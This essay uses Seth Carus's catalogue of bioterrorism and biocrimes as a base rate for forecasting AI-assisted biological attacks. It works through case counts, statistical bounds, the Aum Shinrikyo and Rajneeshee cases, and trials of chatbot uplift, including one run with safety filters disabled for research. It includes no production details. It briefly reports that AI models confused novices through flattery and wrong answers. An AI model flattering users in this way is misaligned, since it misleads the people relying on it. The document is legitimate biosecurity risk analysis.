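# Seth Carus's record of biological attacks as a base rate for AI-assisted bioterrorism

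## What Carus counted and what he found

Terrorists and criminals have rarely attacked anyone with disease-causing organisms or natural toxins, and most of the attacks on record hurt few people. Much of the public evidence comes from W. Seth Carus's *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (1998), a catalogue of every case since 1900 that he could find. Carus wrote it for American officials worried about terrorism. It is now also useful to people who want to estimate how much AI adds to the risk of a biological attack, because they need a figure for the risk without AI.

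A base rate is how often an event has happened in a defined set of past cases or years, used as a first estimate of how often it will happen. Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of success that AI gives beyond other available tools. If a forecaster takes the base rate from Carus's catalogue and then adds uplift, the forecast depends on every choice Carus made about what to count.

### A study begun in 1997

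Carus came to the subject from defence policy. He worked on the policy planning staff in the Office of the Secretary of Defense from 1991 to 1994, then at the Center for Naval Analyses, where he directed a study of how nuclear, biological and chemical weapons would affect a conflict in Korea. He had already published monographs on Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and on biological weapons in the Middle East when he wrote the catalogue at the National Defense University, a Defense Department institution in Washington. The slides of *Biological Weapons* (2018) list him as Emeritus Distinguished Professor of National Security Policy at the university.

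Carus started his catalogue in early 1997 because people were arguing about bioterrorism with hardly any facts. The existing literature was small and mostly theoretical. According to Carus, the first attempt to list all known incidents in an unclassified publication was Ron Purver's, for the Canadian Security Intelligence Service in 1995. The largest attack in the catalogue took place in Oregon in 1984, but the first official account of it appeared only in 1997.

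Carus published the first version of his study in August 1998 and the eighth revision in February 2001. That revision covers cases identified through the end of 2000, so it excludes the anthrax letters of late 2001. It is a little over 200 pages long. The first part is analysis with summary tables, the second describes the cases in prose, and an appendix lists them with a line on why he did or didn't count each one. Anyone who prefers a different definition has to recount from the prose descriptions. Carus called the study a work in progress and encouraged readers to contact him before using the data.

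### What counted as a case

Carus defined bioterrorism as the threat or use of biological agents by non-state actors with political, religious, ecological or other ideological aims. A biocrime is the same conduct for personal motives such as murder, revenge or extortion. A biological agent is a disease-causing organism or a toxin produced by a living organism.

Carus's definition of bioterrorism is broader than the official American ones, which require an intent to intimidate or coerce. He dropped that requirement because it misses two kinds of attacker: groups that want mass death for its own sake, and groups that don't intend to intimidate anyone because they want the outbreak to seem natural. He also didn't judge whether a cause was just, so his category includes both the Polish resistance to Nazi occupation and a Japanese doomsday cult.

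Carus counted cases of use, threatened use, acquisition, attempted acquisition or even an expression of interest, anywhere in the world, whether the target was people, animals, crops or processed food. To count as confirmed, a case needed an authoritative source, such as an official government document, or two apparently independent unofficial ones. Carus left out cases with serious doubt about an essential fact. The best-known example is David Acer, a Florida dentist. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention believed that Acer's patients had caught HIV from him but could not show that he had infected them on purpose, so Carus excluded him from the totals.

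Carus accepted a single source for anthrax hoaxes because newspapers seldom gave them more than a passing report. That is reasonable for hoaxes, but it means the largest category in the catalogue met a lower standard of evidence than the attacks did.

He also left several things out altogether:

- anything a state did in a declared or undeclared war, which removes Japan's biological attacks in the Second World War;
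- killings by health care workers who used biological agents with ordinary medicinal uses;
- suicides;
- infection passed directly from an infected person to someone else;
- cases involving only chemical agents.

Excluding medical cases greatly lowers the death count. In 1983 a Norwegian court convicted Arnfinn Nesset, who ran a nursing home, of murdering 22 patients with a drug derived from a plant toxin. That is more than twice the number of deaths in the confirmed record. Carus admitted that the exclusion was arbitrary, but he had a decent argument for it. Health workers have lawful access to such drugs and to patients who accept injections from them, so their crimes show little about what a terrorist could do.

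Carus set out to study terrorist groups but found only a handful of confirmed cases, so he widened his catalogue to include criminals and covert state operations outside war. He reasoned that criminals and terrorists should face similar technical obstacles, since both have to obtain an agent and make it work. He also thought criminal cases might give early warning of terrorist interest. But he warned against extrapolating too freely from one group to the other. This is a good warning, because someone who wants to kill a relative without being noticed has good reason to keep the attack small.

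### The counts

Carus researched 269 cases. He confirmed 27 of the 54 alleged terrorist cases, 56 of the 82 criminal ones, and 97 of the 113 in which nobody could tell whether the perpetrator was a terrorist or a criminal. The remaining 20 were allegations of covert state activity, and he found the evidence compelling in 11. He kept these out of the main tables, so the ten deaths do not include Georgi Markov, the Bulgarian dissident poisoned in London in 1978.

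That leaves 180 confirmed cases involving non-state actors, which divide up as follows.

| How far the case went | Terrorist | Criminal | Uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used an agent, or tried to | 5 | 16 | 0 | 21 |
| Acquired an agent without using it | 3 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| Showed interest only | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Threat or hoax | 13 | 29 | 95 | 137 |
| Total | 27 | 56 | 97 | 180 |

Three-quarters of the confirmed cases are threats or hoaxes. Nearly all the cases in the uncertain column are anthrax hoaxes, and Carus thought most of them would move to the criminal column if the perpetrators were identified. Without the threats and hoaxes, there are 43 cases worldwide over a hundred years. Someone obtained an agent in 33 of those cases, eight of which were terrorist cases.

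The five terrorist uses differed widely in aim and harm. The Rajneeshees, a religious cult in Oregon, made hundreds of people ill. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried repeatedly to cause mass casualties but, as far as anyone knows, made nobody sick. In 1981 a British group called Dark Harvest protested against old weapons tests by leaving contaminated soil at a government research site, which was unlikely to hurt anyone. The Mau Mau, who were fighting British rule in Kenya, poisoned cattle in 1952. The Polish resistance reportedly used biological agents against German forces. A Polish official claimed 200 German deaths, but nobody has confirmed this and Carus left it out of his casualty figures.

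Of these five groups, then, only Aum Shinrikyo is known to have been aiming at mass murder.

### Who was hurt

The 21 uses caused 881 casualties, including ten deaths, all from crimes. Two cases account for nearly 93% of the casualties: 751 from the Rajneeshee attack and 66 from the crimes of a Japanese doctor, Mitsuru Suzuki. All the other confirmed uses in the century caused the remaining 64 casualties.

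The Rajneeshees, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, moved to a ranch in Wasco County, Oregon, in 1981. By 1984 they were in a bitter dispute with the county government over land use, and two commissioners hostile to them faced re-election that November. The cult's leaders decided to make local voters too ill to vote. In what seems to have been a trial run, members contaminated restaurant salad bars in The Dalles, a town of about 10,000. An estimated 751 people fell ill and about 45 went to hospital, but nobody died. The group had considered a more dangerous organism but rejected it, mainly for fear that the outbreak would attract too much attention, so the absence of deaths partly reflects what the attackers wanted. By early October they had given up on taking over the county.

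Public health investigators studied the outbreak at the time but did not find its cause, and an Oregon official blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. Law enforcement only got credible evidence of an attack about a year later, as the cult fell apart and former members began to talk, so the largest attack in Carus's record could easily have been left out of it.

Suzuki's case shows how uncertain the casualty figures are. Japanese police arrested him in April 1966 over typhoid and dysentery outbreaks that had begun in December 1964. His victims included colleagues, patients and relatives. He told police that he resented the seniority system in Japanese medicine, while prosecutors argued that he wanted typhoid cases for his dissertation. Police counted 200 victims, including four deaths. Carus suspected them of exaggerating, and when he added up the individual incidents he got no more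 than 120 victims, also with four deaths. But prosecutors charged Suzuki over only 66 infections and no deaths, and the table uses the figure of 66. With the police figures, the century's total would be 1,015 casualties and 14 deaths.

The ten confirmed deaths come from seven cases, six of which date from before 1940. Most were ordinary murders. Henri Girard killed two people in France for life insurance money. In India in 1933, Benoyendra Chandra Pandey had his half-brother infected with plague in a quarrel over their father's estate. Tei-Sabro Takahashi, a Japanese physician jealous of rival doctors, caused three deaths in 1936 and 1937, the most of any perpetrator in the table. The one later case is a 1990 killing with HIV-infected blood. None of the perpetrators in the confirmed criminal cases was attempting mass murder. The deaths are therefore decent evidence about how often people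 commit murder with biological agents, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if someone competent tried to kill a crowd.

### Numbers that do not match

Carus's document is inconsistent in several places, most awkwardly on how many attacks hurt people. He refers to 17 cases in which people came to harm, but two pages later he writes that 20 of the 21 uses caused human casualties. The 20 can't be right on his own figures. Only one of the five terrorist uses is known to have harmed anyone, and there were 16 criminal uses, so the total can be at most 17. Even 17 looks one too high, because one of the criminal uses was by New Zealand farmers who illegally spread a rabbit disease in 1997 to get rid of rabbits.

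The appendix doesn't quite match the tables either. Its list of confirmed uses marks 19 cases as counted, but the summary table has 21. Two cases would explain the gap. Carus names the Polish resistance among the five terrorist users in his analysis but rejects the case in the appendix for insufficient information. Graham Farlow, the perpetrator of the 1990 killing, is in the table of deaths but missing from the appendix's list of confirmed uses. Elsewhere in the appendix, Carus marks a claim by the Animal Liberation Front as included but gives only "???" as the reason.

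Some of these inconsistencies are probably left over from earlier revisions. The chapter on case definitions, for example, mentions only 30 possible terrorist cases, while the introduction has 54. The inconsistencies don't change the general picture of few attacks and few deaths, but the figure of 21 is approximate, since adding or removing two cases changes it by about a tenth.

### How Carus read his own evidence

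Carus concluded that bioterrorism is "a low probability, potentially high consequence event," and he thought both sides of the 1990s debate were wrong. Many officials and analysts held that a mass-casualty attack was only a matter of time. Carus objected that planning for imagined catastrophes leads to demands for a response capability no country could build. Others largely dismissed the threat because the record was thin. He blamed that attitude for American intelligence's failure to notice Aum Shinrikyo, even though the cult was openly hostile to the United States.

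The counts support calling bioterrorism low probability. Calling it high consequence relies on the perpetrators' intentions and on models, because no case in the catalogue had consequences on anything like that scale. A few groups clearly wanted to kill very large numbers of people but lacked the means. The models are chiefly World Health Organization estimates of what an attack on a city could do, and Carus pointed out that no attack of that kind had ever taken place. He did not expect the record to hold forever. He wrote that terrorist groups were becoming more willing to kill on a large scale and more technically sophisticated, and that it seemed increasingly likely that one of them would acquire the ability to cause massive casualties.

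Carus later published a broader review, *The History of Biological Weapons Use* (2015), in *Health Security*, covering the literature on biological warfare, bioterrorism and biocrimes. He found that other historians had filled many of the old gaps, but that some supposed uses of biological weapons never took place or rest on poor evidence. The publisher's summary, *What do we really know about the history of biological weapons use?* (2015), adds that illicit use has been more common than many people realise, though with relatively limited effects.

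*A Short History of Biological Warfare* (2017) makes the bigger correction by including the wartime attacks by states that Carus had earlier excluded. Carus wrote that almost all the known victims of biological warfare were Chinese, most of them civilians, killed in Japanese attacks before the end of the Second World War. The figure of ten deaths covers only murderers and terrorists acting without state backing. Even so, Carus judged that the known uses since 1945, by states as well as by terrorists and criminals, were essentially no more advanced than Germany's sabotage operations in the First World War.

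## How often attacks happened and how uncertain the rate is

To turn these counts into base rates, a forecaster has to choose which cases to include and divide their number by the 101 years Carus covered, from 1900 to 2000. The rate depends mostly on the choice of cases, which can move it from almost two events a year to zero.

### Several base rates from one catalogue

| What counts as an event | Events, 1900–2000 | Per year | 95% range, per year |
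|---|---|---|---|
| Any confirmed case, hoaxes included | 180 | 1.8 | 1.5 to 2.1 |
| Someone obtained an agent | 33 | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.46 |
| Someone used an agent, or tried to | 21 | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.32 |
| Terrorists used an agent, or tried to | 5 | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Terrorists made anyone ill | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0003 to 0.06 |
| Mass killing | 0 | 0 | up to 0.03 |

The rates and ranges are simple calculations from Carus's counts. Each range includes the rates that fit the count reasonably well, assuming events happened independently and at a constant rate.

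Each row is a different reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable to the event being forecast. The rate of 0.2 uses a year is a poor choice for a mass-casualty attack because most of those perpetrators targeted particular people. The terrorist uses are more comparable, but they include poisoned cattle and a protest with contaminated soil.

The most relevant groups would be those that set out to kill on a huge scale, but Carus named only two that clearly did, or about 0.02 a year. One was Aum Shinrikyo. The other was R.I.S.E., a small American group of the 1970s whose founders wanted to kill most of humanity so that it could start again. The Chicago police arrested its ringleaders before they used anything. Neither group is known to have made anyone ill with a biological agent.

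### What a century without a mass killing can rule out

Suppose mass killings happen at a constant rate of r a year. The chance of seeing none in 101 years is e^(−101r). The 95% upper bound on r is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, which is (ln 20)/101, or about 0.03. So the record is compatible with any rate up to about 3% a year, or one mass killing every 34 years.

This is a weak limit. If the true risk were one in 50 a year, there would still have been a 13% chance of no mass killing in the whole period. If it were one in 10,000, the chance would have been 99%. The absence of a mass killing therefore favours the lower figure by a factor of about 7.5, which is some evidence but not enough to override a good argument for the higher one. Between one in 500 and one in 10,000 the factor is only 1.2, so the record barely distinguishes those two rates. Lowering the upper bound to one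 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without an event.

Getting a single estimate requires an assumption beyond the data. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data, gives about 1% a year. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives about 0.5%. This twofold difference comes from the choice of prior rather than from any evidence about bioterrorism.

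The same problem affects the baseline in a recent AI risk model. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the chance that one person or a group of up to five would engineer a virus and cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. Without advanced AI help, the estimate is 0.15% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. Going 101 years without such an attack would be 98% likely at the bottom of that range and 24% likely at the top, so the record can't narrow the range much. The record is even less informative than this suggests, because for most of the century nobody had the technology to engineer a virus. If only the last 25 years are relevant, the upper bound from the record rises to 12% a year.

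Average deaths are an even worse guide. Carus's ten confirmed deaths in 101 years come to about 0.1 a year. But he reproduced a World Health Organization estimate that an anthrax attack on a city of a million people could kill 95,000. If such an attack had a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, expected deaths would be 95 a year, nearly a thousand times the historical average, but there would be a 90% chance of seeing no such attack in 101 years. The historical average reflects the risk only if the record is long enough to include the rare attacks that would cause most of the deaths.

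The illnesses in the catalogue show the same pattern on a small scale, since one attack caused most of them. Without the Rajneeshee attack, the century had 130 casualties, or 1.3 a year. With it, the figure is 8.7 a year. Someone doing this calculation at the end of 1983, the year before the attack, would have found no confirmed illness from bioterrorism in 84 years.

### Whether attacks became more common in the 1990s

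These calculations assume a constant rate, but the rate in Carus's data seems to have varied widely. Of the 180 confirmed cases, 153 fall in the 1990s, compared with nine in the 1980s and eight in the 1970s. The 1990s also account for 19 of the 27 terrorist cases. Carus saw an explosion of interest among criminals and thought that terrorist interest was growing too.

Hoaxes account for much of the jump. Of the 153 cases, 94 come from the uncertain column, which is nearly all anthrax hoaxes. Carus also had much better tools for finding recent cases. The big national newspapers had ignored most of them, so he relied on regional papers and searches of full-text databases. He had a decent chance of finding a hoax at an American school in 1999, but almost no chance of finding one from 1929. The trend also changed as he worked. Early on, only three of his 12 terrorist cases were from the 1990s.

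Eight of the 21 actual uses date from the 1990s, or 0.8 a year, compared with 0.14 a year in the rest of the period. If uses were equally likely in every decade, the chance that any decade would have eight or more would be below 1%. But four of the eight were crimes involving HIV-infected blood, which nobody could have recognised before scientists identified the virus in the 1980s. Without them, four of the remaining 17 uses date from the 1990s, and a given decade would have at least that many by chance about 8% of the time.

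Terrorist use of biological agents did not jump in the 1990s. Aum Shinrikyo's is the only case from that decade, and the others date from 1942, 1952, 1981 and 1984. There is therefore little evidence that attacks became more common, although threats probably did, by an unknown amount.

### What the catalogue missed

Carus was virtually certain that he had missed some uses of biological agents, and he thought it impossible to estimate how many. Almost all his sources were in English and most were American, so it is unsurprising that 147 of the 180 confirmed cases were in North America, all but one of them in the United States. Asia had 11, Africa had two and South America had none.

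A single researcher who reads another language can add much to the catalogue. For example, Carus based his accounts of two Japanese doctors, Tei-Sabro Takahashi and Kikuko Hirose, on unpublished work by Masaaki Sugishima, a law professor who had read the court documents. Those two cases account for four of the ten confirmed deaths in the catalogue.

Secrecy hides other cases. In 1932 the Japanese military reportedly tried to infect members of a League of Nations commission investigating the conquest of Manchuria, but the allegation did not become public until 1994. Japanese police learned of Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks only after the cult had collapsed and former members confessed.

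Small attempts are the easiest to miss. Righetti notes that detection of illegal laboratories often seems sporadic, and that operations run by one person or a few people may be even harder to notice. Deadlier attacks are harder to overlook, so the missing cases probably affect the rate of uses much more than the count of mass killings, which is zero. A large attack could still be missing from the record if everyone took it for a natural outbreak.

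Carus warned that his data set was so small that a few more cases could skew the results, especially for casualties. The Polish resistance is a good test case. In September 1943 a Polish liaison officer told the Combined Chiefs of Staff, the joint British and American command, that Polish forces had killed "a few hundred" Germans with disease. Carus put the number at 200. The officer had an obvious interest in impressing his allies. A supposed report by Heinrich Himmler describes a laboratory in a resistance safe house, but it comes through David Irving, a writer whom a British court later found to have deliberately misrepresented historical evidence.

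Carus's decision to leave these deaths out was therefore reasonable, but a great deal depends on it. With the 200 deaths included:

- total deaths go from 10 to 210, or from 0.1 to 2.1 a year;
- deaths from bioterrorism go from none to 200;
- the number of terrorist attacks that made anyone ill doubles to two;
- the number of terrorist uses stays at five, because Carus had already counted the Poles there.

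It would also be harder to claim that no mass killing had occurred, although 200 deaths over a whole campaign is different from 200 in one attack. Under this test, the count of uses changes little but the death rate changes drastically.

### The anthrax letters of 2001

In the autumn of 2001, months after Carus's last revision, letters containing anthrax reached American journalists and members of Congress and killed five people. Peter Bergen, a national security analyst, describes the case in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point. The letters contained phrases such as "Death to America" and "Allah is great", and helped convince the Bush administration that terrorists were now using weapons of mass destruction in the United States. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, who researched biological weapons for the US government, was solely responsible.

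The 2001 anthrax letters are a fair test of the catalogue because Carus finished it before they were sent. Including them hardly changes the overall rate of uses, which rises from 0.21 to 0.22 a year. If they count as terrorism, the number of terrorist uses rises from five to six, the number that made anyone ill from one to two, and the number that killed anyone from zero to one. Total deaths rise by half. The upper bound on the rate of mass killings falls very slightly, since 2001 adds another year without one.

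Based on Carus's record, the estimated chance of terrorists making anyone ill with a biological agent in 2001 would have been about 1%. The anthrax letters sent that year don't refute that estimate, because its range ran from 0.025% to about 5.6%, but they are a reason to favour the upper part of the range. In April 1998, some officials reportedly told a Senate committee that an attack within ten years was highly likely. The record alone implied a lower chance, about 40% for any terrorist use of a biological agent in ten years and 9% for one that made anyone ill.

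It isn't clear that the letters were terrorism. Righetti lists Ivins as a lone-wolf terrorist, but under a definition that requires only an intent to cause harm and no direction from a state or terrorist organisation. Carus required an ideological aim. Ivins died in 2008 without standing trial, so no court examined his motive, and the jihadist phrases are poor evidence of it if he wrote them, as the FBI concluded. The letters would fit best in Carus's uncertain column, which would leave the terrorist rates unchanged and the confirmed number of people killed by bioterrorism at zero.

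### The record up to 2026

Bergen's article in CTC Sentinel describes three jihadist plots since then involving ricin, a plant toxin: one in Britain in 2003, one in Cologne in 2018, and one in India in 2025, when police in Gujarat arrested a doctor linked to an Islamic State affiliate. None of the plotters used ricin in an attack. The article is more a history of jihadist efforts than a count, and it omits, for example, the ricin letter that a Mississippi man mailed to President Obama in 2013, which hurt nobody.

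Pooling chemical and biological attacks gives a much higher recent rate, but that rate mostly reflects chlorine attacks. Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, and the Islamic State later used chlorine devices dozens of times. Forecasts that pool weapon types have the same weakness. Righetti cites a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%, and whether they were right depends largely on whether the chlorine bombs in Iraq count.

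Tin and colleagues (2022) counted 33 attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019 in the Global Terrorism Database, a public list of terrorist incidents. These attacks caused nine deaths and 806 injuries. The rate is 0.66 attacks a year, about seven times the rate of terrorist uses in Carus's catalogue from 1970 to 2000. Much of the difference probably comes from how events are counted, since a database can list every letter in a series separately. The two sources differ much less on harm. The Rajneeshee attack alone would account for 751 of the 806 injuries, and the anthrax letters for five of the nine deaths.

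No terrorist or criminal is known to have carried out a mass killing with a biological agent since Carus stopped counting. Adding those years extends the period to 127 years and lowers the upper bound from 3% to 2.4% a year.

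## Whether past failures predict attacks by people with AI help

All of these rates apply to future attacks only if future attackers resemble past ones. They might not if AI lets people succeed who would otherwise have failed. Whether AI will do that depends on why past attacks were so rare and did so little harm. The two common explanations lead to opposite conclusions about AI.

### The argument from motive

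The reassuring explanation is that hardly anyone wanted to do it. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Few people want to kill large numbers of strangers.
2. Those who do can use guns and bombs, which are easier.
3. Anyone who still preferred a biological weapon could already find instructions.
4. AI mostly supplies information, so it will change little.

Versions of this argument are much older than chatbots. In *Rethinking Bio-Chemical Dangers*, Sokolski (2001) questioned the presumption that something like Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway was likely to happen in America on a larger scale. He counted 71 terrorist acts with chemical or biological agents since 1900, which together had killed one American. His paper came out in April, months before the anthrax letters killed five more. RANE's *Bioterrorism Sudden Death Overtime* (2007) argues that even the biological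 attacks that partly worked cost more and achieved less than conventional attacks with guns and bombs.

Carus quoted the terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins, who wrote in 1985 that "Terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead." Carus wasn't convinced this would hold. He thought the moral barriers must be fragile because so many people had considered biological agents, and he judged that the most serious constraint had probably been "operational rather than moral". Biological agents are harder to use than other weapons for many purposes, and guns and bombs are enough to murder even several hundred people.

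This supports the claim about guns and bombs but undermines the conclusion about AI. If attackers choose guns because biological weapons are hard to use, making those weapons easier to use could change their choice. Guns and bombs also wouldn't be enough for someone who wants to kill millions.

Carus's evidence supports the claim that instructions were already available. He found that getting hold of an agent had never been much of an obstacle, and that a considerable number of perpetrators had used printed manuals that were on sale before the internet. But his evidence also shows that the manuals were of little help. He found no case of anyone successfully producing one particular toxin often described as easy to make, and no perpetrator who had grown an agent that took real skill to grow.

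People had the information and still failed, so the argument from motive holds only if AI is roughly as useful as a manual. That is doubtful, because a manual can't answer questions about an experiment that has just gone wrong. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that even for plain information, asking one question is starkly different from hunting for the pieces yourself.

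### The argument from skill

The worrying explanation starts from the people who did want mass death:

1. A few groups tried to kill on a huge scale.
2. They failed because they lacked the skill.
3. AI supplies skill.
4. So their failures say little about what similar people will do with AI.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. The warning is fair, but a forecaster can't use it to estimate how far the future will depart from the record. The reasons R.I.S.E. and Aum Shinrikyo failed matter for that estimate, and lack of skill was not the only reason in either case.

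Two Chicago college students, Steven Pera, 18, and Allen Schwander, 19, created R.I.S.E. Pera had dropped all his courses except biology. He volunteered at a hospital laboratory until the staff noticed that he was growing cultures unrelated to their research, destroyed the cultures and threw him out. The group had seven or eight members. In January 1972 two recruits, apparently alarmed by the plan, went to the police, who arrested Pera and Schwander two days later.

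The police believed the attack was days away when the informers stopped the plotters. Carus thought attacks of this kind were much harder to carry out on a large scale than people feared, so a lack of skill might well have stopped the plotters if the informers had not.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that AI gives an attacker adaptable guidance while preserving the secrecy of working alone. This helps an attacker who needs other people only for their expertise. It would have helped R.I.S.E. less, because its founders reportedly wanted recruits to survive the catastrophe and start a new master race.

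### Why Aum Shinrikyo failed

Aum had almost everything an attacker could want, yet every biological attack it attempted failed, which makes it a harder case for anyone who finds the record reassuring or alarming. It had about 10,000 members and at least $300 million, and the man who led its biological work had researched genetic engineering at Kyoto University. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes the programme as the most extensive by any non-state group. Press accounts list nine targets between 1990 and 1995.

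David Franz, a former commander of the US Army's infectious disease institute, told the Senate in 1998 that a mass-casualty biological attack would take state sponsorship or a large, well-funded and very competent terrorist programme. Aum was large and well funded, but its scientists evidently weren't competent enough to carry out such an attack. The cult did make nerve gas, which it used to kill 14 people in 1995.

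Carus thought too little was known to explain the failure, beyond apparent mistakes in producing or spreading the agents. A team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, later interviewed key members, some of them on death row. NTI credits those interviews with providing new information about a programme that Carus had to reconstruct mostly from journalism and a Senate staff report.

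Even the accounts Carus used describe several kinds of failure by Aum Shinrikyo. Some were technical, but one looks more like bad judgement, because the cult first tried to use a product at around the time it failed a test on animals. An attempt on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 failed because the member preparing it apparently had qualms and substituted something harmless, and the cult used nerve gas there five days later.

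Good advice might well have fixed the technical mistakes. A competent adviser can tell a team that it has misidentified a problem, and Aum had years and plenty of money to act on such advice. This is the best evidence in the record for the argument from skill. But advice only helps people who listen to it, and it wouldn't have done anything about the member with qualms. AI also may not give people like this good advice. According to Transformer, tests by Google and Anthropic found that their models sped up experts' research but confused novices, partly through poor strategic judgement and partly through flattery, which would be little help to people already ignoring a failed test.

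### How much training the perpetrators had

Carus also recorded whether perpetrators had any scientific or medical training, which gives a broader test of whether skill was the barrier.

| Training | Terrorist | Criminal | Uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific or medical | 4 | 17 | 2 | 23 |
| None known | 6 | 24 | 6 | 36 |
| Unknown | 17 | 15 | 89 | 121 |

Of the 23 cases where the perpetrators had training, 16 involved a physician or someone with a doctorate in microbiology. Of the 36 cases where the perpetrators apparently had no training, they acquired an agent in about six (Carus gives both six and five) and used it in only one.

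Many of those 36 cases were never serious attempts, so the single use among them is weaker evidence than it first seems that untrained people can't carry out a biological attack. Eight were extortion plots, for instance, and the only extortionist Carus knew to have possessed an agent had a doctorate in microbiology. One in 36 is therefore not a success rate, which would require knowing how many untrained people seriously tried. The nearest figure Carus has is the six or so who acquired something.

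The cases in which the perpetrator's training is unknown are a bigger gap. Of these 121 cases, 91 were anthrax threats, which Carus reasonably assumed came from people without expertise. That leaves 30 cases, and among terrorists the training is unknown in 17 of 27. If a few of those cases involved competent amateurs, the pattern would look quite different.

Carus wrote that everyone who had made a victim ill had at least basic scientific or medical training, but four pages later he named an exception. Graham Farlow, who carried out the 1990 killing with HIV-infected blood, was a prison inmate with no known training. He attacked one man at close range, which takes almost no skill. The case still fits Carus's more general view that the expertise an attacker needs depends on how much of an agent they want and how they mean to spread it.

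Perpetrators often relied on other people's expertise. Carus found that small groups generally had one person with technical knowledge, whom the others directed or supported. Two murderers in the catalogue had no relevant skills and enlisted unscrupulous doctors. If AI could do the expert's job, it would matter most to people who have no expert to ask.

### Whether the skilled and the willing are different people

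Many biosecurity researchers think the main protection is that very few people have both the skill to make a biological weapon and the desire to use one. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, as Transformer points out, yet attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University comments there that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use a biological weapon. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, accepts that the overlap is small but worries that AI could remove this protection by giving the skill to people who already have the motive.

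Suppose one person in a million would attempt an attack, and one in a hundred would have the skill to succeed. If skill and intent are independent, one person in 100 million has both. If AI raises the share with the skill to one in ten, the number of people with both goes up tenfold.

Skill and intent are probably related, though it isn't obvious in which direction. People who want to do something difficult often learn how, or recruit people who know, as Aum Shinrikyo did. If half of would-be attackers already had the skill they needed, giving it to the rest could at most double the number of capable attackers.

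However, people seldom attempt what they think is impossible. Righetti assumes that laboratory biologists with doctorates make attempts about ten times as often per head as science graduates do. If they do so partly because they expect to succeed, the rarity of attempts does not prove that few people are willing, and AI could increase the number who try as well as the number who succeed. Kempkey and colleagues judge that AI-assisted planning is likely to increase both, with physical obstacles limiting how severe the attacks become. They add that they are judging only the direction of the effect, not its size.

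People persistent enough to complete the years of careful work a doctorate takes may be less drawn to mass murder than people who aren't. AI can shorten the learning, but it can't remove the months of dull laboratory work. Carus's cases don't settle whether persistent people are less likely to attempt attacks. Aum kept trying for five years, while Pera, a C student, had dropped nearly all his courses.

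Carus found 43 cases with a lone perpetrator, of which 37 were criminal and six uncertain. None was clearly terrorist, although he couldn't tell the group's size in 19 of his 27 terrorist cases. Lone terrorists may not be interested in biological agents, or they may not have tried because they had no expert to help them. If the second explanation is right, AI could change that.

### What trials of AI help have found

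Until recently, most of the evidence on uplift came from written tests and planning exercises. In a 2024 exercise summarised by Carpenter and colleagues, the research organisation RAND asked teams playing terrorists to plan a biological attack and found that a chatbot made little difference to them. In 2025, however, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on SecureBio's test of laboratory troubleshooting, which was meant to measure knowledge people normally get from experience.

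Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this carries over to a real laboratory. Righetti was one of the senior authors, and the funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters turned off.

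The participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks that together modelled building a virus, using a harmless stand-in. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher or protocols. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference easily explained by chance.

That doesn't show that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. On growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in an unplanned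 analysis, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6.

Participants with AI got further through the intermediate steps, but heavier users did no better than light users on the cell task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. On one of the core tasks, the models frequently gave wrong answers that the novices apparently couldn't recognise. The available models included o3, which had outscored the virologists on a test of troubleshooting. Its high score therefore didn't mean much help for people who didn't know what to ask.

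*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also recruited novices, 57 of them, but all of its tasks were on a computer. That kind of study can't detect the problem Hong and colleagues ran into.

The laboratory trial is reasonable evidence that mid-2025 models do not give novices large uplift, but it is a poor guide to what a determined group could do. Attackers could take far longer than eight weeks, and some would have more training. However, they would also have to get materials, set up a laboratory and avoid notice, which the trial left out, and public models normally have their filters on. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.

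AI companies have become more cautious. In December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but said it wasn't sure how its test results translated into real-world uplift. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as reaching its lower biology threshold, which concerns help with known types of chemical or biological weapon. In November it judged that its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance.

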